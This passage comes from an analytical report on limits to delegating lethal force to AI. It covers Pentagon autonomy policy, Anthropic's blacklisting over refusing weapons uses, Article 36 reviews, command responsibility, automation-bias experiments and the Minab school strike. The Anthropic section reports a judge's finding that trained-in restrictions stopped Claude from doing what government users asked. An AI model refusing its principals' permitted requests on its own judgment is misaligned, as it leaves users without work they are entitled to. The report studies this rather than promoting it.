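The text supports this criticism. A commander who sends a drone to search for six hours has made one decision, and the directive does not specify whether six hours, or even sixty, is too long. The waiver also makes the review weakest in an urgent war, when the pressure to delegate is greatest.

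The Pentagon's spokesperson defended the directive to DefenseScoop as a way to ensure that the department can field autonomous weapons "safely, responsibly, and in accordance with the law" if it needs them. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play a growing part in weapons, which was a reason to keep the policy up to date. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist behind the adoption-capacity theory, ran the office that received requests for review.

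A flexible standard is reasonable up to a point, because a gun protecting a ship from missiles needs much less supervision than a drone looking for gunmen in a town. A single rule for both would be either useless or dangerous. As Just Security points out, "meaningful human control" isn't much clearer than the directive's wording. But the Pentagon could keep a flexible standard and still set firm limits for certain cases, such as requiring a person to approve any attack aimed at people. It chose not to, so Human Rights Watch has the better argument about how much the directive guarantees.

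### A new doctrine and an order to revise

In April 2026, without telling the public, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the manual that explains how American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual says that a person currently starts each action, and envisions systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it. It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

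This sentence puts the argument from competitive pressure into an official manual. It is good evidence that senior officers take the argument seriously, but weaker evidence that they have acted on it, because it appears in a chapter about the future and is qualified by "may". The manual also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Nothing in NDTV's account suggests that the manual replaces the directive's reviews.

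A Pentagon official, when asked about the manual, said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of what American forces do today, but the directive doesn't require it. Statements like this probably help explain why so many people think it does.

On 5 June President Trump's memorandum on AI and national security gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

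The White House did not say whether the new version should be stricter or looser. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, controllable and consistent with the chain of command, but also for faster adoption. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that it makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, responsible for the use of AI.

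No revised directive seems to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting manual. Congress would probably know, because the Pentagon has to notify it of any change. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules, though it may no longer be in force.

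One of Hegseth's recent orders shows how the Pentagon could weaken the reviews while keeping them in place. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and if an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. Haste is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but applying the same procedure to autonomous weapons in general would make it much easier for a nervous official to approve a weapon than to refuse one.

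### Anthropic's attempt to set a limit by contract

Anthropic tried to impose a stricter limit than the directive's. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It said AI was not yet reliable enough to be used safely in such weapons. After negotiations failed, Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. According to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

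On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the two designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, and that such restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

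Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still seemed to be pending in early December.

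The appeals court decided that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that won't help build fully autonomous weapons, but not whether the Pentagon may use them. If other companies offer similar models without the restriction, Anthropic's refusal may delay a weapon only until the Pentagon switches suppliers. A limit shared by every leading AI company would be a much stronger brake, but Trump's June memorandum makes such a limit harder to sustain. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which bars companies from blocking systems the armed forces depend on. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time.

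If the Pentagon's AI really does not select targets, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have barely restricted it in the short term. The Pentagon may have refused because it eventually wants weapons that the condition would rule out, or because it won't let any company tell it how to fight. Michael stressed the second reason when he welcomed the ruling, saying that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

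### The Senate's attempt to set one by law

Congress can set limits that the Pentagon can't escape by changing suppliers. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense policy bill would legally require human judgment over autonomous weapons. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive at will but would need Congress to change a statute.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes most of the text on AI in the committee's bill as supportive of the Pentagon's plans to use more of it. The bill also includes a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, for the Pentagon to study whether relying on AI causes troops to lose essential skills.

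How much a law requiring human judgment would restrain the Pentagon depends on the law's wording. If Congress only copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard would become permanent but no clearer, and the Pentagon would still decide what counts as appropriate. The law would restrain the Pentagon more if it defined the phrase, required a person's approval for certain attacks, or limited the deputy secretary's power to waive reviews.

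The House version is less demanding. It would have the Pentagon update its directive, taking into account many of the issues the Senate bill covers. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by early December, so House and Senate negotiators could still weaken or drop the Senate's requirement.

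## Legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36

Most countries have a legal duty to review new weapons, whatever their defence ministries say about autonomy. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026).

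### How a review works

If an army wants a drone that hunts missile launchers by itself, its lawyers first decide whether Article 36 applies. A drone that carries a warhead is a weapon, but the duty to review also covers "means of warfare", which Buchan takes to include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. He thinks Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs, which suggested people and buildings to bomb in Gaza, needed a review even though officers made the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain does not need one.

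The lawyers then check whether a treaty specifically bans this type of weapon, as treaties do for chemical weapons. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, although governments are considering one, so the drone would pass this check unless it carried a banned warhead.

A new weapon must also comply with general rules. It fails the review if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target. It also fails if its normal use causes soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries that serve no military purpose. Because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, the lawyers judge it by its expected use.

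Finally, the reviewers decide what limits to place on the weapon's use. No general rule bans incendiary weapons, for example, but Buchan thinks a reviewer should let an autonomous incendiary weapon attack only empty vehicles and buildings, because burning people would cause unnecessary suffering. The drone's reviewers might similarly approve it for open desert but not for towns.

### Which countries review weapons

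Few countries are known to review new weapons under Article 36. Buchan cites a 2019 count, from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, of fewer than 20, which is less than one in eight of the states that have joined the protocol. Some others may do so without disclosing it, but most probably neglect the duty.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review new weapons. The Pentagon has required reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, but it regards them as its own policy and denies that Article 36 binds it. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees in part, arguing that every state must ensure respect for the laws of war and can't do so without checking its weapons.

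Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, asked nine governments how they carry out reviews. The lawyers' power varied a great deal:

| Country | Who reviews | Effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Defence ministry commission chaired by the military chief | Binding once the minister approves it |
| New Zealand | Director of Defence Legal Services | Binding, with no appeal |
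| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled |
| Belgium | Defence ministry commission | Advisory, but usually followed |
| Sweden | Independent body of legal, medical, technical and military experts | Advisory |
| United States | Lawyers authorised by the service or agency that wants the weapon | The Pentagon may not buy a weapon that fails |

An American lawyer reviewing a weapon usually can't impose conditions on its use on her own, though she can recommend training or rules for operators. Her review is separate from the senior policy review under Directive 3000.09. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but has no general requirement to review other means of warfare. A 1979 Army regulation counts a component as part of a weapon system only if it has a "direct injuring or damaging effect". Targeting software like Maven could therefore escape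 both the legal and the policy review.

### Why autonomous weapons are hard to review

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave most questions about targets to the soldier who will fire it and her commander. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. The Pentagon told Boulanin and Verbruggen that such targeting issues generally don't determine whether a weapon is lawful.

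An autonomous weapon makes some targeting decisions itself, so its reviewer has to judge in advance what a commander used to judge on the spot. Buchan describes a soldier who hears rustling in a wood and fires blindly into it. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence of an ambush from that wood. A reviewer who approves a machine gun two years earlier can't know which situation it will be used in. A commander can still make some of these judgements before launching an autonomous weapon, but she can do less once it is searching by itself.

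The drone's surroundings can matter more than its design. In the desert, for example, it might mistake one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher and pass five trucks on a typical search, so it would make a mistake about once in 200 searches. Near a town, rain and clutter might raise the same software's error rate to one in 50, and the drone might pass 100 trucks. It would then misidentify an average of two trucks per search.

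Engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the drone misidentifies fewer than one truck in 1,000. A drone that misidentified one truck in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The engineers would need a similar number of trials for each new setting. If they then retrained the software, the earlier trials would no longer count as tests of the same weapon.

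Test results may also mislead. Buchan notes that developers often can't explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good results may be partly due to luck. The network's training data may be incomplete or biased, which makes its behaviour unpredictable in unfamiliar places. A system that continues to learn after approval may behave in ways that nobody tested. An enemy can also deceive it, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle.

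Older review methods were not designed for weapons that select their own targets. Dutch reviewers usually left a weapon's reliability to the officials buying it. That makes sense for a rifle that sometimes jams, because the main danger is to the soldier holding it. But if a weapon that selects its own targets is unreliable, using it may be unlawful.

### Repeated reviews, test data and limits on use

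Australia has gone further than most countries in adapting its reviews. Under its 2024 guide, lawyers will review an autonomous weapon at every stage, from the first idea to its use in service. Buchan thinks this goes beyond what Article 36 requires. He would require a new review only after a material change, such as altering defensive software so that it can attack an enemy's network. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count.

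His test works well for visible changes, but retrained software can behave very differently while keeping the same name, purpose and appearance. Australia's approach is safer for weapons that learn, though it could overwhelm the lawyers. Sweden's review body was handling two or three weapons a year in 2017, while a single drone updated weekly could require 52 reviews a year. A workable compromise would be to rerun the tests after each update and repeat the legal review when the results changed.

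Buchan would also require engineers to convince the reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they couldn't, the reviewers might allow it only for defence, only in stable surroundings, or only under a person's direct control. If those limits were impossible or inadequate, the reviewers might have to reject the system.

He imagines an armed vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer could use the test data to give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions, but a commander whose troops are under attack in a storm will be tempted to send the vehicle anyway.

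States have different rules on when to review a weapon again. Britain's policy is to do so after any change in the weapon's use or capability, and American lawyers may do so if the change is large enough. Dutch reviewers can make a later review a condition of approval. Most of these rules were not written for AI, and they leave open how much a model must change before it counts as modified. In 2022 Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States jointly proposed good practices for reviewing autonomous weapons, but other states don't have to follow them.

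### Whether reviews restrain armed forces

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, considers national reviews an inadequate answer to autonomous weapons. States don't have to disclose their reviews, no international body checks them, and there are no agreed standards for conducting them. Two countries could therefore examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions. The group also objects that reviewers look at one weapon at a time, whereas its main concern is a general loss of human control over force.

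Few legal reviews are known to have stopped a weapon. Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey describes review procedures in detail but names no weapon that failed a review. German officials told them that law alone can settle only a few cases, such as when a treaty bans the weapon outright. In most other cases, the review provides criteria for a decision that also depends on politics, money and military need.

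A review can stop a weapon without formally rejecting it, so the lack of known refusals is weaker evidence than it looks. Dutch reviewers warn the service early if they are likely to reject a weapon, so that it can withdraw the request or propose a different one. They also approved very few weapons without conditions, so their reviews do limit how soldiers use new weapons.

Defenders of reviews say lawyers have the most influence while engineers are still designing a weapon. Swiss reviews begin when officials draft the specifications, and Sweden's reviewers can urge design changes. Belgian reviewers recommended guidelines on safe distances for weapons meant to be non-lethal. Such changes are improvements, but a military loses much less by making them than by giving up a weapon's ability to choose targets.

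The reviewers usually work for the defence ministry that wants the weapon. Sweden is a partial exception, because its review body is independent, but that body can't issue a binding refusal. In the United States, Army lawyers review the weapons the Army wants to buy. Even honest lawyers may be reluctant to block a weapon their service's leaders badly want, especially when the law is unclear. Reviews are therefore probably a modest brake on delegation, mainly by narrowing its scope.

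### Ten days to review a counter-drone weapon

Competitive pressure can also shorten the reviews. In 2017 the Pentagon had no fast track for legal reviews, although Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand did. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone weapons now generally gives lawyers ten days to finish after they receive the necessary information, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, won't need extensive review, ExecutiveGov reports.

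Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It removed a deputy general counsel's role in helping to coordinate the reviews, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Services must now send completed reviews to the Pentagon's central legal office through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401. Hegseth created the task force to lead the Pentagon's counter-drone work, and its spokesman said in October that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). Officials must also record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The correction concerned the deputy general counsel's role, so the ten-day limit probably still stands.

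Ten days may be enough to review a jammer or a gun that fires nets. It would be very short for a gun that picks its own targets near a busy airport, because the lawyers would have to understand how engineers tested it and what the tests didn't cover. The limit is somewhat flexible, since the ten days start only when the lawyers have the information they need, and the word "generally" allows exceptions. A lawyer could ask for more test data before the ten days began, but might then have to justify a recorded delay.

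The memo shows that reviewers are under pressure to work faster, but not that their reviews have become worse. The weapons it covers are also easier to review than launcher-hunting drones, because their intended targets are machines. In its announcement, the Pentagon said that the memo doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. The memo encourages services to share reviews, which could save time without weakening the reviews, as long as each service checks that it will use the weapon in the same way.

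### What governments could disclose

Governments could show how much reviews matter without publishing weapon designs. Each year, they could report how many weapons they reviewed, how many they rejected or approved with conditions, and how many requests a service withdrew after an early warning. Sweden's review body already reports to its government annually, and Swedish law lets people ask for decisions that aren't classified.

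The most useful figures would cover reviews of autonomous weapons. Reviews would be a strong brake if lawyers had repeatedly made engineers remove a mode that let drones choose human targets and rivals had then fielded similar drones with that mode, but a very weak one if almost every autonomous weapon had passed with only a standard reminder to obey the law. To judge the effect of the ten-day limit, the Pentagon could compare reviews of similar weapons from before and after September 2026. If lawyers imposed far fewer conditions or requested more test data much less often, that would suggest they were approving weapons they would once have questioned.

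## Command responsibility, blame and officers' willingness to delegate

Once a weapon has passed its legal review and entered service, the officers who use it may have to answer to a court, an inquiry or a promotion board for what it does. Fear of blame could therefore make them slower to delegate decisions to the weapon, or quicker if they can blame it instead.

### What a commander answers for

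A commander who orders a war crime is guilty of it. Under the separate rule of command responsibility, a commander can also be held responsible for crimes he did not order but let his subordinates commit. The best-known case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. Prosecutors did not prove that he had ordered the killings, and his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from his units. An American military commission still sentenced him to death for failing to control his men. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand, and the Americans hanged him in February 1946.

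Critics objected that Yamashita might have died for crimes he knew nothing about, and later treaties specify what a commander must have known, or should have known, to be held responsible. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, a superior is responsible if he knew of a subordinate's crime, or had information from which he should have known of it, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it. Article 87 obliges commanders to teach their troops the rules, stop violations and discipline offenders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers a military commander who knew or "should have known" of crimes by forces under his effective control.

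Article 28 sets a looser standard for civilian leaders than for military commanders. Civilian leaders are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. A minister who pushes for faster automation therefore runs less legal risk than the general who carries it out.

Convictions under these rules are rare. The International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes by his militia in a neighbouring country. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not taken into account how little a distant commander could do.

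The United States has joined neither treaty, and it has applied a more lenient standard to its own officers than it did to Yamashita. In 1971 a military judge instructed the jury that Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, was liable only if he had actually known of the killings. The jury acquitted him. Lesser penalties are a greater threat to American officers. Military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and a written reprimand can end a career without a trial.

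### The responsibility gap

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. A machine can't commit a war crime because war crimes require a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge. If a colonel launches a drone to hunt missile launchers and the drone destroys a school bus, nobody under her command has committed a crime that she failed to prevent.

An officer who launches a drone could still be guilty in her own right if she knew it would hit buses. A court could then treat her like an officer who shells a village. But she may have relied on tests showing one mistake in 1,000, without noticing that engineers had run them all in a desert. That may be careless, but under the Rome Statute carelessness is generally not enough for a war crime.

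In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that using weapons that make their own choices is unethical, because war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates and rejects each. The programmers can't foresee everything the machine will do, and they may have warned the military about its limits. The commander doesn't control the machine's choices, so blaming him for them would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compares using such a machine to sending children to fight, since children also act on their own without being fully responsible.

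The main reply is that somebody always decides to use the weapon. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers, commanders and civilian leaders share responsibility because they set the conditions in which the weapon acts. Armed forces already think this way about human soldiers, whose choices commanders don't fully control either.

This reply seems right for existing weapons. A drone that compares camera images with pictures of launchers has no will of its own that could break the link between the colonel's decision and the result. She took a known risk, as a gunner does when he fires a shell that may land short. Sparrow's argument would be stronger for a machine whose behaviour nobody could reasonably have predicted. A practical weakness of the reply is that if ten people share responsibility for a family's deaths, each may have done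 too little wrong for any court to convict.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use, and for obeying the law of war, NDTV reported. But neither the doctrine nor the requirement in Directive 3000.09 for "appropriate levels of human judgment" gives officers a standard for how much checking is enough.

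Some officers want that standard before the next war. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI. She has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. She has never met the people who built the intelligence picture, and no Australian procedure covers the situation. The article proposes that a second officer approve the riskier strikes, and that units record which model made the recommendation and how it was verified. Those records would show an inquiry whether the officer had been careful.

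### Blame as a reason to refuse or accept

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about gaining credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials hand risky decisions to somebody else, or follow fixed procedures so that they can claim to have had no choice, and a targeting program could help an officer do both.

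Promotion boards, like voters, probably punish harmful mistakes more than they reward successes. An officer may earn a line in her annual report for twenty good strikes but lose her career over one that kills a family, which gives her a reason to refuse an autonomous weapon. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. An officer who keeps a drone on the ground and lets a launcher escape will usually be punished less than one whose drone hits a bus, unless the launcher is then used to sink a ship.

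*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) refers to research suggesting that people tend to blame the machine when a team of humans and machines makes a mistake. If that holds at inquiries, using software may give officers some protection from blame.

An officer may refuse a safer weapon or accept a more dangerous one depending on how blame is assigned, as an example with invented numbers shows. When she approves each strike herself, she makes a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 and receives one unit of blame for each mistake. A drone makes only one such mistake per 100 strikes, but an inquiry would blame her three times as heavily for it because it would think her reckless to trust a machine. She would refuse the drone, because she could expect 3 units of blame with it and 2 without it. If the manufacturer instead took three quarters of the usual blame, she would accept even a drone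 that made 4 mistakes per 100 strikes, because she could expect only 1 unit of blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish gives a reason to expect heavier punishment for the person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The operator absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that blaming the pilots drew attention away from automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

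A later case fits her idea even better. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

An officer who expects to be the crumple zone would probably resist nominally supervising fifty drones, but she might be content with a weapon that leaves her no role after launch. Elish's idea therefore predicts resistance to hurried human supervision more clearly than resistance to full autonomy.

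Leaders can also make refusal riskier, as Hegseth's counter-drone rules do for officials who approve weapons. Similar rules for field commanders could make using a machine the safest choice for their careers.

### What troops and officers say

Surveys show what makes military personnel trust machines, but they have barely covered blame. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who call in air support and could be killed by a misdirected bomb. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) discusses what the findings mean for the Pentagon's growing investment in drones. When both the aircrew and the ground troops would be in great danger, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft, according to a figure quoted in a critical reply on the military affairs website War on the Rocks.

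These troops were judging drones that people flew from the ground, so their answers are weak evidence about delegation. Some of their distrust may also have come from a technical limitation that a better camera might fix. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a drone's crew see the battlefield through a narrow "soda straw", while a pilot overhead can look around.

Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, addressed delegation more directly in an October 2023 experiment. His subjects were officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including how precise the AI was, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust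 in the technology, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Precision had a large effect on trust, which averaged 0.59 when the AI was moderately precise and 0.70 when it was as precise as possible. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when a person kept some control. Both precision scores are above the midpoint of the scale, so these officers were wary rather than hostile.

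Lushenko expected officers to trust AI more if America's adversaries also used it, but he does not list this among the main influences he found. Officers may still use a machine they don't trust because a rival has adopted it. Lushenko also found that international regulation increased trust, and he suggests that such rules might help spread responsibility when civilians die. Officers may trust regulated weapons more because they want to avoid blame, or simply because they believe the weapons are safer. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it did not vary who would be punished for a mistake.

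Cadets seem to hold similar views. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) surveyed them in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*. Kahn and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

Senior commanders have expressed the same caution in public. AP reported in June 2026 that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI choosing targets, but said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. He did not mention who would answer for a failure.

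### Whether officers lean on machines too much

People who describe themselves as cautious may still accept whatever a screen shows them. Researchers call over-reliance on a machine "automation bias" and unjustified rejection of its advice "algorithm aversion". Horowitz and Kahn tested both in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found a curved relationship between knowledge of AI and over-reliance, in which people who knew a little were more prone to over-reliance than those who knew a lot.

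Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer.

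The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the civilians. They were also more sensitive to the adviser's quality, and switched nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. They responded similarly to human and AI advisers. In the easier rounds, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the trials in which it contradicted them, and the cadets made this error less often. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training against automation bias could work.

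The comparison between cadets and civilians is weaker evidence for training than it seems. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who can do a task well have less reason to take advice about it, regardless of what they know about AI. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. Nobody's career depended on the result, so the experiment can't show how officers behave when they fear an inquiry.

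### Conduct in war

Troops' behavior in combat doesn't always match what they tell researchers. The reply to Macdonald and Schneider in War on the Rocks cites the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, where a unit commander described endless demand for armed drones although other aircraft were available. The commander was speaking in an Air Force news release, so he had a reason to praise the drones. Drones can also stay overhead for hours, and troops in a street battle may ask for an aircraft they trust less because it is there. Still, if the distrust in the survey was real, it did not stop troops from using drones.

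Crews have sometimes wrongly rejected a machine's information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had the correct information but the crew, under great stress, believed something else. The defense secretary disciplined nobody, and the captain later received a medal for his period in command.

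Later American inquiries were not much harsher. After a gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted none. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, it punished nobody. People chose the target in all three cases, so the cases don't show whether delegating to a machine would bring an officer more blame or less. They suggest that an American officer who makes an honest mistake has little reason to fear prison and somewhat more reason to fear for her career. Fear of blame is therefore probably a modest brake on delegation in the United States, though it could be stronger in a country whose courts convict officers.

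### The inquiry into the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike, would investigate (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told reporters that the missiles were American, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

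No one appears to have publicly answered for the strike. By mid-October the inquiry had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said top Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, but had not made a final decision on the timing. No report seems to have come out by early December, and the Pentagon had not named anyone as having been disciplined. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that this finding is not binding.

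What commanders knew beforehand could matter a great deal in law. An opinion article, Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), relays a CNN report that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data. The Pentagon has not confirmed the report, but if it is true, they would find it harder to present the strike as an honest mistake.

AI played some part, though how much is uncertain. No autonomous weapon was involved. The error began with intelligence that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility years after walls had separated the school from the base. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. They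 also blamed haste and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, which psychologists call an error of omission. They had delegated a check to the software, though no one had ordered them to and the software apparently was not built to do it. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These functions have reportedly caught some errors, but they also give staff a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to strike.

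## Communications technology and civilian control of operations

Officers may distrust a machine because they could be blamed for what it does, while a president may worry that he can't stop it. If he wants to keep a war small, he will prefer weapons that someone he trusts can watch and call back. An aircraft flown by radio is easier to watch and call back than a pilot over enemy territory, but a drone that searches for targets without any radio contact is much harder. His wish for control could therefore lead him to buy the radio-controlled aircraft and reject the drone.

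American presidents have been able to intervene in distant battles for decades. According to the foreword to a monograph by the retired Army colonel Lloyd Matthews, the circuits linking the Pentagon to far-off commands also let a president give a commander orders in real time. Presidents have done so less often than officers' complaints suggest, and when they did, new technology was seldom the main reason.

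### Choosing targets over lunch

From March 1965 to October 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed a list of 94 fixed targets, which the Pentagon's top lawyer approved. President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, rejected the list and chose targets a week, and later a month, at a time.

Parks (1982) describes in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* how Johnson chose targets at a Tuesday lunch with a few advisers, usually without any military officer present. A single sheet for each target listed its military value, the risk to American aircrew, the likely civilian deaths and the danger to foreigners. Everyone graded the target, and Johnson looked at the average grade before deciding. The group also set the number of aircraft, the weapons, the route and the time. According to Air & Space Forces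 Magazine's *Rolling Thunder*, General Joseph Moore, who commanded many of the early raids, complained that if bad weather made his aircraft miss their slot, he had to cancel the strike and start again.

Officers objected that the rules helped the enemy. Pilots could attack anti-aircraft missiles in a populated area only if the missiles were firing at them, so the North Vietnamese put missiles in populated areas. Civilians also misjudged some targets. Military planners wanted to bomb a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year for North Vietnam's 15,000 supply trucks. McNamara's staff played down its importance because it made only 30 tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer.

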